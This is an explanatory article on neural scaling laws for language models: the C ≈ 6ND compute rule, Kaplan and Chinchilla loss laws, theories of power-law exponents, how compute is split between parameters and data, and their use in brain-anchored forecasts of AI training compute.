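# Neural scaling laws and the parameter and data counts they imply for training large models

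## Parameters, data, compute and the question put to scaling laws

A neural scaling law is a measured relation between a neural network's size, the amount of data and computation used to train it, and the error that remains. Researchers find these laws by training many networks of different sizes and fitting a curve to the results. *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues, 2020) did this for language models, the kind of network behind chatbots, using models that ranged from under a thousand to 1.5 billion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training). The curves were smooth enough that developers could use small training runs to plan large ones.

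Forecasters also used the same curves to estimate the cost of training a network that does about as much computing as a human brain. Neuroscientists can roughly estimate the brain's rate of computation, but that does not determine how many training examples an artificial network of the same capacity would need before it became useful. A scaling law can provide an estimate of that number if it holds at sizes far beyond those at which it has been measured.

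### How a language model learns

A neural network is a long calculation with adjustable numbers called parameters. The number of parameters, N, is the usual measure of a model's size. GPT-3, a language model OpenAI introduced in 2020, has 175 billion parameters.

A language model processes text in pieces called tokens, which are common words or fragments of words. The 16.2 billion words that Kaplan and colleagues collected came to 22.9 billion tokens, or 0.71 words per token, close to the usual rule of thumb of three quarters of an English word. Training data, D, is the number of tokens the model processes in training. If it processes the same text twice, the tokens in that text count twice. GPT-3's 300 billion training tokens included English Wikipedia about 3.4 times, but less than half of the filtered web pages its developers had gathered.

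In a forward pass, the model takes in text and calculates a probability for every token that could come next. The loss penalizes the model for giving the true next token a low probability. It is the negative natural logarithm of that probability, averaged over many tokens and measured in nats. A model that always gave the true token a probability of one half would have a loss of 0.69 nats, and one that always gave it one tenth would have a loss of 2.3. A model that gave equal probability to all 50,257 tokens in Kaplan and colleagues' vocabulary would have a loss of 10.8.

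Training starts from random parameters. After each batch of text, a backward pass computes the gradient, which lists how the loss would change if each parameter changed slightly. The training program uses the gradient to adjust all the parameters slightly in the direction that lowers the loss. GPT-3's training took on the order of 100,000 such updates, most of them on batches of 3.2 million tokens. Researchers measure the loss on text held out of training to check that a model has learned something that generalizes beyond its training text.

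The arithmetic in a training run is counted in FLOPs. One FLOP is a single addition, subtraction, multiplication or division of two real numbers in a computer's floating-point format. The total number of FLOPs in a run is its training compute, C, while FLOP/s, or operations per second, is a rate that describes a processor or, with much more guesswork, a brain. Carlsmith (2020), in *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?*, puts the V100, the type of chip used to train GPT-3, at about 10^14 FLOP/s.

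### What a power law means

The curves that Kaplan and colleagues fitted are power laws. For models with ample data, the loss L depends on the parameter count as

L = (N_c / N)^α

where N_c is a constant and α is the exponent. Taking logarithms of both sides gives

log L = α log N_c − α log N

which is the equation of a straight line with slope −α. So if one plots the loss against the parameter count on axes where each step is a multiplication by ten, the points fall on a line, and the exponent is its steepness.

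The exponent also determines how much the loss falls as models grow. A tenfold increase in parameters multiplies the loss by 10^−α. Kaplan and colleagues measured an α of about 0.076 for parameters, so a model ten times larger has a loss about 16 percent lower, and one twice as large has a loss about 5 percent lower. Each further tenfold increase removes about 16 percent of the remaining loss. Halving the loss by adding parameters alone would require a model some 9,000 times larger, since 2^(1/0.076) is about 9,000.

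Text is partly unpredictable, so there is presumably a floor, the irreducible loss E, below which no model can go. Where a fitted law includes this floor, the excess loss above it follows the power law, and a plot of the raw loss bends as it nears E. The straight line also describes only the runs that have been made. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on the theory of deep learning, treats the power law as a local empirical model rather than a universal theorem, with a slope that can differ between experimental regimes. The line is easy to extend beyond the observed runs, which is a large part of its appeal to forecasters and also the main reason to be careful with it.

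### Six operations per parameter per token

Training compute depends almost entirely on N and D. Nearly all the computation in a language model is matrix multiplication, in which each parameter multiplies one incoming number and the product is added to a running sum. That is one multiplication and one addition, so a forward pass uses about 2 FLOP per parameter per token.

The backward pass costs twice as much, because it has two things to calculate. One is the sensitivity of the loss to each parameter, which the update needs. The other is the sensitivity to each intermediate value inside the network, which the calculation needs in order to work its way back from the last layer to the first. Each takes about as much arithmetic as the forward pass, which makes 4 FLOP per parameter per token. Adding the forward 2 gives 6, and over a whole training run

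C ≈ 6 × N × D.

For GPT-3 this is 6 × (1.75 × 10^11) × (3 × 10^11), or about 3.15 × 10^23 FLOP. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020), the paper that introduced the model, reports 3.14 × 10^23 from the same calculation with a slightly more exact parameter count. A single V100 running continuously at 10^14 FLOP/s would take about a century to do this much computation.

The shortcut leaves out some arithmetic that involves no parameters. Language models of this type, called transformers, compare each token with the earlier ones in the text. This operation, called attention, takes more compute per token when the model reads a longer text at once. By Kaplan and colleagues' formula, it takes about 5 × 10^9 FLOP per token for GPT-3, against 3.5 × 10^11 for the rest of the forward pass, so ignoring it changes the total very little. Attention matters more with long texts, and in a model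 of GPT-3's shape it would take as much compute as the rest of the forward pass at about 150,000 tokens of context. GPT-3 itself could read only 2,048.

The factor of 6 also assumes a dense model, one that uses every parameter on every token. Google's T5 models have two halves and pass each token through only one, so the GPT-3 paper counts 3 FLOP per parameter per token for them. Other designs use a much smaller fraction of their parameters on each token. The table lists four of the models in the GPT-3 paper, and the last column is the token count divided by the parameter count.

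| Model | Parameters | Training tokens | FLOP per parameter per token | Training compute (FLOP) | Tokens per parameter |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | 174.6 billion | 300 billion | 6 | 3.14 × 10^23 | 1.7 |
| GPT-3 2.7B | 2.65 billion | 300 billion | 6 | 4.77 × 10^21 | 113 |
| RoBERTa-Large | 355 million | 2,000 billion | 6 | 4.26 × 10^21 | 5,600 |
| T5-11B | 11 billion | 1,000 billion | 3 | 3.30 × 10^22 | 91 |

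In the two middle rows, RoBERTa-Large, an earlier language model, and the 2.7-billion-parameter version of GPT-3 took nearly the same training compute. The GPT-3 version has over seven times the parameters, while RoBERTa-Large processed nearly seven times the tokens. The formula C ≈ 6ND gives the compute for any pair of N and D, but it doesn't show which pair makes better use of that compute. The full-size GPT-3 was trained on 1.7 tokens per parameter, far below the ratio of about 20 that the Chinchilla scaling law later made standard.

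### From the cost of running a model to the cost of training it

Forecasts of AI based on the brain's computing power are older than scaling laws. In the classic ones, Hans Moravec and Ray Kurzweil asked when affordable computers would match the brain's rate of computation. Carlsmith's report estimates that rate in much more detail. He thinks it more likely than not that 10^15 FLOP/s is enough to match what the brain does, given the right software, and he finds estimates from 10^13 to 10^17 FLOP/s plausible.

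But a rate of this kind describes only the compute needed to run a finished system. Training the system takes far more, because it means running it a great many times. Carlsmith's example is ResNet-152, an image classifier that uses about 10^10 FLOP to label one picture and took about 10^19 to train, a billion times more. By the arithmetic above, a dense language model takes 2N FLOP to run on one token and 6ND to train, so training takes 3D times as much compute, or about 900 billion times as much for GPT-3.

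N has dropped out of this ratio, but the multiplier that turns running compute into training compute still depends on the amount of data. Even if one knew the brain's FLOP/s exactly, and so the compute needed to run a comparable model, one could not work out the training compute without knowing how much data to use. A model with 3 × 10^14 parameters could be trained on a billion tokens or on ten million billion. The second run would take ten million times as much compute as the first, while the first would waste nearly all of the model's capacity. The forecaster therefore needs a rule for how much data to use with a model of a given size, and looks to scaling laws for one.

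The whole conversion then goes as follows.

1. Take the brain's FLOP/s as a guide to the running cost of the model, F, in FLOP per *subjective second*. A subjective second is the amount of running that corresponds to one second of human thought. Epoch AI, a research group, explains it through reading speed: people read three or four words a second, so a language model's subjective second is the time it takes over three or four words, however fast the hardware is. For GPT-3 that is four or five tokens and between 1 and 2 trillion FLOP, some 500 to 700 times less than Carlsmith's 10^15.
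2. Turn F into a parameter count. Existing networks do a fairly steady number of FLOP per parameter in each forward pass, and a model working at human speed would make some number of passes per second. Dividing F by the product of the two gives N.
3. Turn N into a data count with a scaling law of the form K × N^γ, where K is a constant and γ is the data exponent. If γ is 1, ten times the parameters call for ten times the training samples; if it is 0.5, for about three times.
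4. Allow for slow feedback. A model that predicts text learns something from every token, but one that learns to run a business might wait a long time for each useful signal. The effective horizon length, H, is the number of subjective seconds of running that one useful sample takes on average.
5. Multiply. Training compute = F × H × K × N^γ.

For ordinary language modelling, the last formula matches 6ND except for a factor of three. One sample is one token, F × H is the compute needed to process it, about 2N, and K × N^γ is D, so the formula gives 2ND. The factor of three is missing because the formula has no separate term for the backward pass, but this hardly matters when H alone could be anywhere from a second to several years.

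The steps differ greatly in reliability. The arithmetic of step 5 is safe, and anyone can check the FLOP per parameter of an existing network. The figure for the brain's FLOP/s is a guess, with a range of several factors of ten. The data law in step 3 comes from real measurements, but of models far smaller than the one in question. Because the law raises N to the power γ, a modest error in γ causes a larger error in the data estimate with every factor of ten by which the law is extrapolated. All five steps also rest on the assumption that a network with about the brain's computing power, trained on the amount of data the law gives, would be able to do what brains do, which no scaling law for loss can establish.

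The best-known use of this conversion is *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors*, a draft report that Ajeya Cotra wrote in 2020 for Open Philanthropy, the grant-making organisation that had also commissioned Carlsmith's work. Cotra asks when it might become affordable to train a "transformative" model, one whose many running copies would change the world at least as profoundly as the Industrial Revolution did. The "biological anchors" are quantities from organisms that serve as starting points for estimating training compute. Two of the six hypotheses are based on direct counts of operations, over a human childhood and youth or over the whole evolution of nervous systems. The other four use a parameter count and a scaling law, and the most heavily weighted of these centre on a brain-sized model of about 3 × 10^14 parameters. Karnofsky, in *Forecasting transformative AI*, a summary for lay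 readers, called the report the most informative forecast he knew of, but warned that it needs a fairly large number of uncertain assumptions. When Cotra posted it for comment, in *Draft report on AI timelines*, she described its specific estimates as "very much in flux". Well over a hundred later forum posts and comments link to that announcement, the most recent of them from July 2026.

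## How loss falls as parameters, data and compute grow

To work out a data count from a parameter count, a forecaster needs to know how loss changes with each. Researchers estimate this by fitting curves to training runs that vary in model size, amount of data or both.

Training runs are comparable only if each comes close to the lowest loss that its model size and data allow. A learning rate (the size of each update to the parameters) that suits a small model may be badly wrong for a large one, and the curve then reflects poor tuning as well as size. One remedy, used in *Amortizing Scaling Law Construction Costs* (2026), is to train each combination of size and data with several settings and keep only the best result, but the compute required soon becomes large. In *Logarithmic-time Schedules for Scaling Language Models with Momentum*, Ferbach, Paquette and colleagues (2026) trained models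 with 45 million to 2.6 billion parameters. They searched for good learning rates on the smaller models, then used a fitted formula to choose the rates for the largest. Their project still took the equivalent of about 22 years on a single Nvidia H100 chip.

### Power laws in four fields

In *Deep Learning Scaling is Predictable, Empirically* (2017), Hestness, Narang and colleagues at Baidu gave the first broad evidence that error falls as a power law as training data grows. For each of four kinds of task, they took subsets of the training data, each about twice the size of the one before, with sizes spanning two to three orders of magnitude. For each subset, they searched for the model with the lowest error on a fixed set of test examples. On logarithmic axes, the results fell close to straight lines, but the slopes differed widely.

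| Task | Exponent for data | Fall in error from ten times the data |
|---|---|---|
| Predicting words | 0.066 | 14% |
| Predicting characters | 0.094 | 19% |
| Translation | 0.128 | 26% |
| Speech recognition | 0.299 | 50% |
| Image classification | 0.35 | 55% |

The rows use different measures of error, so the percentages are only roughly comparable. Even so, networks improve most slowly on text. Statistical theory had mostly led researchers to expect exponents of 0.5 or 1, but the measured exponents for text were far lower.

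Hestness and colleagues found nothing that changed the exponent for a given kind of data. Two quite different networks for predicting words had exponents within about 1 percent of each other. Changing the optimizer, the procedure that turns gradients into updates, lowered the loss for character prediction by about 5 percent at every data size but left the exponent the same.

The straight line held only over a middle range of dataset sizes. With fewer than about 25 images per category, the image classifiers did no better than guessing. With enough data, a model of fixed size stopped improving. A speech recognizer with 1.7 million parameters levelled off at around 170 hours of audio, and one with 6 million at around 860 hours.

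### Parameters and data in one formula

This levelling off means that a curve for data alone is incomplete. In *A Constructive Prediction of the Generalization Error Across Scales*, Rosenfeld and colleagues (2019) trained models on a grid of sizes and data amounts for nine image and text datasets. Increasing either model size or the amount of data while holding the other fixed lowered the error until it settled at a level that depended on the fixed one. The simplest function that behaves this way is the sum of a term that shrinks as a power of model size, a term that shrinks as a power of the amount of data, and a constant.

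Rosenfeld and colleagues added a correction for very small runs, where models do no better than chance, and fitted the formula to 42 to 49 runs per dataset. To test extrapolation on a large image dataset and a large text dataset, they fitted the formula to models with at most a sixteenth of the full parameter count, trained on at most an eighth of the data. The mean and spread of its prediction errors for the larger runs were both under 5 percent. They offered the formula only as a good approximation, and their largest models had only about 45 million parameters.

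### Three laws for language models

Kaplan and colleagues extended the measurements to much larger models the following year, and they measured the effects of parameters, data and compute separately instead of starting from a joint formula. For the parameter law, they trained models on all their text until the loss had almost stopped falling. For the data law, they trained a single large model on subsets as small as 22 million tokens and stopped each run when its test loss no longer improved. For the compute law, they looked for the lowest loss that a model of any size reached with a given amount of training compute.

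Loss falls as a power of the parameter count with an exponent of 0.076, so a model ten times larger has a loss 16 percent lower. The exponents for data and compute are about 0.095 and 0.050, so ten times the data lowers the loss by 20 percent and ten times the compute lowers it by 11 percent. The gain from compute is the smallest because compute is split between a larger model and more data, and a tenfold increase is not enough to grow both tenfold.

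The shape of the network had little effect on loss. A model with 6 very wide layers had a loss within 3 percent of one with 48 narrower layers. This helps forecasters, because they might get a parameter count from an estimate based on the brain, but not the number of layers.

Kaplan and colleagues saw no bend at the upper end of their curves and fitted no irreducible loss, although they noted that the curves must flatten before they reach zero. Without an irreducible-loss term, their parameter law gives a loss of 1 nat per token at 8.8 × 10^13 parameters and 0.91 nats for a brain-sized model. These figures are credible only if text is that predictable, and the fit provides no evidence about whether it is.

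### Floors in images, video and mathematics

For other kinds of data, the loss visibly levelled off towards a minimum. Henighan, Kaplan and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Autoregressive Generative Modeling*, trained transformers to predict images pixel by pixel, compressed video piece by piece, and the answers to school-style mathematics problems character by character. In every case the loss followed a power law plus a constant, which is the minimum. The exponent for parameters was 0.24 for 8-by-8-pixel images, 0.13 for 32-by-32-pixel images, 0.24 for video and 0.16 for mathematics.

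Henighan and colleagues interpret the constant as the entropy of the data, meaning the unpredictability that remains even when the true probabilities are known. The loss above the constant then measures how far the model's probabilities are from the true ones. For the 8-by-8 images, the constant is about 602 nats per image, and models with around a billion parameters came within a few nats of it. By the fitted law, getting within 1 nat would take about 1.6 × 10^23 FLOP, roughly half of what GPT-3 used. For the 32-by-32 images, the same calculation gives 2 × 10^46 FLOP. Most of the difference comes from the smaller compute exponent, which is 0.10 instead of 0.19.

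The mathematics results suggest that a fitted constant is not always entropy. Each problem has one correct answer, so a perfect solver would have a loss of zero. But the fitted constant was 0.28 nats when Henighan and colleagues varied model size and 0.14 nats when they varied compute. The test problems were harder than the training problems, which may be why the curves appeared to level off above zero.

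Larger models can also be more useful even when the loss is already close to its floor. When Henighan and colleagues retrained their image models to name the object in a picture, performance kept improving with model size as a power law, even at sizes where the loss on predicting pixels had nearly stopped falling. They could not yet find a floor for language, even with results from GPT-3.

### The additive law and the irreducible loss

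Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, fitted a floor for language. They trained over 400 models with 70 million to 16 billion parameters on 5 to 500 billion tokens, and described the final losses with

L(N, D) = E + A / N^α + B / D^β.

"Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models" (2022) models loss as L(N, D) = E + A/N^α + B/D^β, where N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens. The fitted values were E = 1.69, A = 406.4, B = 410.7, α = 0.34 and β = 0.28. Rosenfeld and colleagues had earlier used the same three-term sum, with a correction for small models and datasets, where error levels off at the rate expected from random guessing.

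E is the irreducible loss, which Hoffmann and colleagues identify with the entropy of natural text. A / N^α is the loss added because a network with N parameters cannot represent the ideal predictor, however long it trains. B / D^β is the loss added because training stops after a limited number of updates on a limited sample of text. For Chinchilla, their 70-billion-parameter model trained on 1.4 trillion tokens, the parameter term is 0.083 nats and the data term is 0.163. Adding E brings the total loss to about 1.94 nats, of which E makes up seven eighths.

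The table applies this law to models with unlimited data, for which the data term vanishes.

| Parameters | Parameter term (nats) | Loss (nats) | Fall from a model a tenth the size |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^8 | 0.774 | 2.46 | |
| 10^9 | 0.354 | 2.04 | 17% |
| 10^10 | 0.162 | 1.85 | 9% |
| 10^11 | 0.074 | 1.76 | 5% |
| 10^12 | 0.034 | 1.72 | 2% |

Each tenfold increase in parameters cuts the parameter term by 54 percent, since 10^−0.34 is 0.46. But that term makes up less of the total loss each time, so the total falls by a smaller percentage with each increase. Under Kaplan and colleagues' law, the loss would fall by 16 percent every time.

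The first two rows also help explain how exponents of 0.076 and 0.34 can describe similar models. A straight line through these two losses on logarithmic axes has a slope of 0.08, almost the value Kaplan and colleagues measured. Between 10^9 and 10^10 parameters, the slope falls to 0.04. So if the loss has a floor and the fit leaves it out, the line can fit well over a limited range while its exponent is several times too small. *Resolving Discrepancies in Compute-Optimal Scaling of Language Models* (2024) found the same effect for compute, where a fit that includes a floor gives an exponent of about 0.1, twice Kaplan and colleagues' value.

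The two formulas predict very different losses for a brain-sized model trained on unlimited data. The additive law predicts a loss just 0.005 nats above its floor of 1.69, while the law without a floor predicts a loss of 0.91 nats. The two groups used different text and tokens, so their losses are not strictly comparable, but this is unlikely to explain such a large gap.

The additive form is now standard, and *Amortizing Scaling Law Construction Costs* still fits the same five constants in 2026. E is still the hardest to interpret. No language model has reached this loss floor, so researchers have to extrapolate its value from the fitted curve, and an error in E also shifts the fitted exponents. Each estimate of E applies only to one mixture of text and one tokenization.

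### Why the curves are power laws

How far one can trust these curves beyond the measured range depends partly on why they have this shape. According to *Neural Scaling Universality* (Liu and Gore, 2026), the most common explanation is that power laws in the loss come from power laws or other regularities in the data.

Utkarsh Sharma and Jared Kaplan proposed in 2020 that the exponent depends on the data's intrinsic dimension, the number of independent ways in which examples vary. Photographs of one object on a turntable may have a million pixels each, but they differ only in the object's angle, so they lie along a one-dimensional curve in the space of possible images. In general, the data lie on a manifold, a surface of some dimension d. Suppose a network with N parameters divides this manifold into about N patches and fits a linear function on each. Each patch is about N^(−1/d) across.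 If the target function is smooth and curved, the error on a patch is proportional to the square of the patch's width, and the loss is proportional to the square of the error, so the loss falls as N^(−4/d).

This formula implies that text has a dimension of about 12 if the exponent is 0.34, and about 53 if it is 0.076. The theory predicts that the exponent stays constant as models grow, whatever the architecture, as long as the data have the same dimension at the finer scales that larger models resolve. The exponent could be different for different data.

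*Explaining Neural Scaling Laws* (2021), by Yasaman Bahri and colleagues, distinguishes cases where the dimension matters from cases where it does not. When a small model has far more data than it can use, the data affects the loss only through sampling noise. The variance of an average over D examples is proportional to 1/D, so the loss approaches its limit as 1/D, with an exponent of 1 for any kind of data. Bahri and colleagues call this the variance-limited regime. In the resolution-limited regime, a shortage of either parameters or data restricts how much detail the model can capture, and the exponent depends on the data.

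The derivation of the resolution-limited exponent assumes that the eigenvalues of a covariance matrix fall off as a power law, as *Models of Heavy-Tailed Mechanistic Universality* (2025) states. These eigenvalues measure the variation along each direction the network uses to describe its data. The exponent stays constant as long as the eigenvalues keep falling at the same rate. If a series of runs passed from one regime to the other, the slope of its loss curve would change.

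Eric Michaud and colleagues suggested in 2023 that networks learn separate skills, starting with those that are useful most often. If the k-th most common skill is needed with a frequency proportional to 1/k^(1+α), a model with room for n skills minimizes its loss by learning the n most common. The skills it doesn't learn contribute a loss proportional to 1/n^α. If n grows in proportion to the parameter count, the loss falls as a power law in the parameter count with exponent α.

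The same reasoning gives an exponent for data. A model needs a minimum number of examples to learn a skill, so the number of skills it can learn from D tokens is proportional to D^(1/(1+α)), and the data exponent is α/(1+α). Using Hoffmann and colleagues' parameter exponent of 0.34 for α gives a data exponent of 0.25. They measured 0.28, which is fairly close, but Liu and Gore cite a later fit to the same runs that gives 0.37. The theory predicts constant exponents only as long as rarer and rarer skills follow the same frequency law. If there were no more skills to learn, or if the frequency of rare skills fell faster, loss would stop following the same power law.

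All these theories attribute power-law scaling at least partly to the data. *On the origin of neural scaling laws* (2026) reports power-law scaling in models trained on random walks through networks of points, which have no explicit power-law structure. This is evidence that the data need not contain a power law.

### Predicting an exponent in advance

Until 2026 no theory had predicted the exponent for a real language from measurements of its text. Cagnetta, Raventós and colleagues (2026) did so for the data exponent in *Deriving neural scaling laws from the statistics of natural language*, which makes their theory the most convincing of those based on data. They start from the idea that a model can use a word far back in the text only if its training data contains enough examples to distinguish a real correlation from chance. Correlations between tokens n places apart weaken as n^(−q),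 while the noise in estimating them from D tokens shrinks as D^(−1/2). The distance over which a model can use context therefore grows as D^(1/(2q)). The unpredictability of the next token falls towards its limit as n^(−p) when the model can use n earlier tokens, so the data exponent is p/(2q).

Cagnetta and colleagues measured p and q for a collection of simple children's stories and for a set of Wikipedia articles. The formula, which has no adjustable constants, gave 0.185 for the stories and 0.141 for Wikipedia. They then trained transformers of two designs from scratch, and the loss fell at rates consistent with both predictions. But the experiments were small, and the usable context reached only a few tens of tokens. It is not yet known whether the theory still works for models that train on trillions of tokens and read 100,000 at once.

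In this theory, the exponent is a property of the text and stays constant only if the correlations keep weakening at the same rate over longer distances. In the Wikipedia articles, the rate changed at around 32 tokens. The predicted exponent of 0.141 is based on the rate for shorter distances, so the theory implies that the exponent should be different for a large enough training set.

By contrast, Liu and Gore argue that the exponents are nearly independent of the data. Their explanation begins with softmax, which turns a model's raw scores into probabilities. As a model becomes confident in its predictions, softmax makes the gradient shrink so quickly that the excess loss falls only as the inverse cube root of training time. Each time the excess loss halves, it then falls one-sixteenth as fast. In a single pass through the data, training time is roughly proportional to the number of tokens,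 so the data exponent is one third.

One proposed explanation for how loss falls with model size divides the excess loss into two parts. The first is inversely proportional to the network's width, because the network has to pack more features into its internal vectors than they have dimensions. The second is inversely proportional to depth, because the layers mostly average out one another's errors. The parameter count N grows as width squared times depth, so if width and depth grow in proportion, each is proportional to the cube root of N, and the excess loss falls as N^(-1/3). In this account, the data and the architecture affect only the coefficients, and the exponents are the same at any scale.

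Hoffmann and colleagues' exponents of 0.34 and 0.28 are close to the predicted one third. So are the exponents of 0.31 to 0.37 that Liu and Gore found for training time in four Pythia models with 70 million to 12 billion parameters. *Emergent One-Third Scaling Law as Attention Tries to Concentrate* (2026) extends the argument to the softmax inside attention layers, where toy models also gave an exponent of one third. Henighan and colleagues' results are harder to reconcile with the prediction. They also used transformers with softmax and fitted a floor, but found parameter exponents between 0.13 and 0.24 for images and video. *Statistical Properties of Training & Generalization* (2026) warns that exponents can change with how the data is processed, and that the power law itself may be an artifact of fits that allow too few alternatives.

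Liu and Gore suggest that their theory and that of Cagnetta and colleagues could each be right at a different stage of training. Early on, a model spreads its probability over many tokens, softmax has little effect on the rate of learning, and the statistics of the text set the exponent. Later, the predictions sharpen and the exponent rises to about one third. If so, a law fitted only to short runs would underestimate the gains from longer ones. Equal exponents for parameters and data would also mean that the two should grow in the same proportion as compute increases, as Hoffmann and colleagues found from their measurements.

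## How a compute budget is divided between parameters and data

Since C ≈ 6ND, doubling the parameters under a fixed compute budget halves the number of tokens the model can be trained on. A model that is too small lacks the capacity to use all the data, while one that is too large runs out of compute when more training would still lower its loss substantially. The compute-optimal size lies in between, where the loss is lowest. How fast this size grows with the budget determines the data exponent γ.

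### Minimising the loss at fixed compute

The best split follows from the additive law, L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β. Pearce and Song (2024), in *Reconciling Kaplan and Chinchilla Scaling Laws*, work through the calculation. Substituting D = C/(6N) leaves the loss as a function of N alone:

L(N) = E + A × N^(−α) + B × (6N/C)^β.

As N grows, the parameter term falls and the data term rises. At the minimum, the derivative with respect to N is zero:

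−αA × N^(−α−1) + βB × (6/C)^β × N^(β−1) = 0.

Multiplying by N and writing D for C/(6N) again gives

α × A/N^α = β × B/D^β.

The left side measures how much the loss falls for a small percentage increase in parameters, and the right side how much it falls for the same percentage increase in data. At fixed compute, 1 percent more parameters means about 1 percent less data, so the split is best when the two gains are equal.

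GPT-3 was far from this point. With Hoffmann and colleagues' constants, its parameter term is 0.061 nats and its data term 0.251, which makes the left side 0.021 and the right side 0.070. One percent more data would have lowered its loss more than three times as much as 1 percent more parameters.

Solving the condition for N, and then for D, gives

N = G × (C/6)^a and D = (1/G) × (C/6)^(1−a),

where a = β/(α + β) and G = (αA/βB)^(1/(α+β)). The allocation exponent a depends only on the two loss exponents.

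If the parameter count N grows with compute C as C^a and the data D grows as C^(1−a), then D grows as N^γ, where γ = (1 − a)/a, which also equals α/β. When a is 0.5, γ is 1, so data grows in proportion to parameters. When a is 0.73, γ is 0.37, so increasing the parameters tenfold requires only 2.3 times the data.

Kaplan and colleagues measured loss exponents of 0.076 for parameters and 0.095 for data, so a given percentage increase in data lowers the loss more. Because the data term shrinks faster, data needs to grow less than parameters to keep the two terms in balance. The formula gives a = 0.095/(0.076 + 0.095), or 0.56, which slightly favours parameters. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) notes that Kaplan and colleagues' advice to spend most new compute on parameters seems at first to contradict their own exponents. Theexponents do support favouring parameters, but they do not explain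 why Kaplan and colleagues arrived at 0.73.

Loss also changes very little with model size near the optimum. Under the additive law, a model twice the best size for Chinchilla's budget, trained on half the data, has a loss only about 0.005 nats higher. Making up the difference would take about 16 percent more compute. Kaplan and colleagues' formula gives a similar result: models between 0.6 and 2.2 times the best size need at most 20 percent more compute to reach the same loss. This lets developers choose a smaller model that is cheaper to run, but it also makes the optimum hard to measure, because small errors in the losses can move the apparent minimum a long way.

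### Kaplan and colleagues' two data rules

Kaplan and colleagues gave two rules for how much data a model needs. The rules have different purposes and different exponents, and a forecaster's choice between them matters a great deal.

The first rule concerns overfitting. A model that passes over a small dataset many times begins to memorise it, and its loss on new text stops falling. D in this rule is therefore the amount of distinct text, not counting repeats. Kaplan and colleagues trained models of many sizes on subsets of their data and fitted

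L(N, D) = [(N_c/N)^(α_N/α_D) + D_c/D]^α_D.

In this formula, the penalty for having too little text depends only on the ratio of N^0.74 to D. The exponent 0.74 is the ratio of the two fitted loss exponents, 0.076 and 0.103. Kaplan and colleagues counted a penalty as negligible if it was no larger than the variation between runs with different random starting points, which they put at roughly 0.02. The condition then becomes

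D ≥ 5,000 × N^0.74.

"Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models" estimates that a model with a billion parameters needs about 23 billion tokens of distinct text to limit overfitting, roughly the size of the paper's whole dataset. A model eight times larger needs about five times as much text. The paper did not tune dropout, a technique that discourages memorising, for each model and dataset, so better tuning might change the requirement.

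The second rule gives the amount of data that makes the best use of compute when the model sees each piece of text only once. It comes from a formula for how the loss falls during training:

L(N, S) = (N_c/N)^0.077 + (S_c/S)^0.76,

where S is the number of updates. If every update uses the same number of tokens, S is proportional to D, and the earlier derivation applies with 0.76 as the data exponent. It gives an a of 0.91. The value Kaplan and colleagues measured at a fixed batch size was 0.88.

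They then corrected for batch size. Averaging the gradient over more tokens makes each update more accurate, but beyond the critical batch size, the extra tokens are mostly wasted. This size is smaller early in training, when the loss is high, so a fixed batch of half a million tokens wastes compute in small runs. After the correction, the best parameter count grows as C^0.73 and the data as C^0.27, which makes γ about 0.37. Nearly all the extra data goes into larger batches, while the number of updates grows only as C^0.03.

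Training under the second rule stops early, when the loss is still about 10 percent above the level the model would eventually reach. Researchers at the time usually trained until the loss was much closer to that level. Kaplan and colleagues calculated that, compared with training to within 2 percent of that level, their method reaches the same loss with 2.7 times as many parameters, 7.7 times fewer updates and 65 percent less compute.

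For a model with a billion parameters, the two rules differ by only about a factor of two. For a trillion parameters, the overfitting rule requires 3.8 trillion tokens, nearly thirty times the roughly 130 billion required by the compute rule. Kaplan and colleagues saw that this gap made their own results contradictory, because if developers kept following the compute rule, the predicted loss would eventually be lower than so little text allows, even with no repetition. They estimated that this would happen at about 10^12 parameters and 9 × 10^23 FLOP, give or take an order of magnitude, and concluded that their laws must fail at or before that point. GPT-3, trained the same year, used more than a third of that compute.

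The compute rule nevertheless strongly influenced developers. Hoffmann and colleagues list several of the largest language models of the next two years, including the 178-billion-parameter Jurassic-1 and the 530-billion-parameter Megatron-Turing NLG. These models had up to three times as many parameters as GPT-3 but trained on no more than its 300 billion tokens.

### Three estimates from over 400 models

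In 2022, Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind again measured the best split of compute between parameters and data, estimating the allocation exponent in three ways. Most of their models had more than 500 million parameters, whereas many of Kaplan and colleagues' models had fewer than 100 million.

In its first approach, "Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models" trained models of 70 million to over 10 billion parameters, each in four runs of different lengths, with the longest 16 times the shortest. At each of 1,500 compute values, it found the model size with the lowest loss, then fitted a power law relating those sizes to compute.

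The second approach was to train models of many sizes at each of nine compute budgets between 6 × 10^18 and 3 × 10^21 FLOP. For each budget, plotting final loss against model size gives a U-shaped curve, because models that are too small or too large have higher losses. A parabola fitted to each curve gives the best model size for that budget, and a power law fitted to the nine best sizes gives the exponent a.

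For the third approach, Hoffmann and colleagues fitted the additive law to the final losses of all these runs and used the formula derived above. The table gives the results, with the 10th to 90th percentile range from repeating the fits on random subsets of the data. The last column gives the best model size for 5.76 × 10^23 FLOP, the compute DeepMind had used to train an earlier model, Gopher.

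| Approach | Allocation exponent a | Range | Data exponent γ | Best size for Gopher's compute |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest loss along training curves | 0.50 | 0.488–0.502 | 1.00 | 67 billion |
| Valleys at fixed compute | 0.49 | 0.462–0.534 | 1.04 | 63 billion |
| Fitted additive law | 0.46 | 0.454–0.455 | 1.17 | 40 billion |

All three exponents are far below 0.73, and all three approaches imply that Gopher, with 280 billion parameters, was several times too large. The valley method gave similar exponents on two other datasets, 0.50 for a collection of web pages and 0.53 for computer code.

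Small differences between the three exponents matter when the laws are extrapolated. The approaches give 20, 20 and 27 tokens per parameter for a model with a billion parameters, and 22, 29 and 143 for one with ten trillion. The figures of 27 and 143 come from the additive law, and a later re-fit of the same runs raises its exponent to 0.51.

### Chinchilla against Gopher

To test the prediction, Hoffmann and colleagues trained Chinchilla with about the same compute as Gopher but with fewer parameters and more data. Chinchilla has 70 billion parameters and trained on 1.4 trillion tokens, or 20 tokens per parameter. Gopher has 280 billion parameters and trained on 300 billion tokens, or about 1.1 per parameter.

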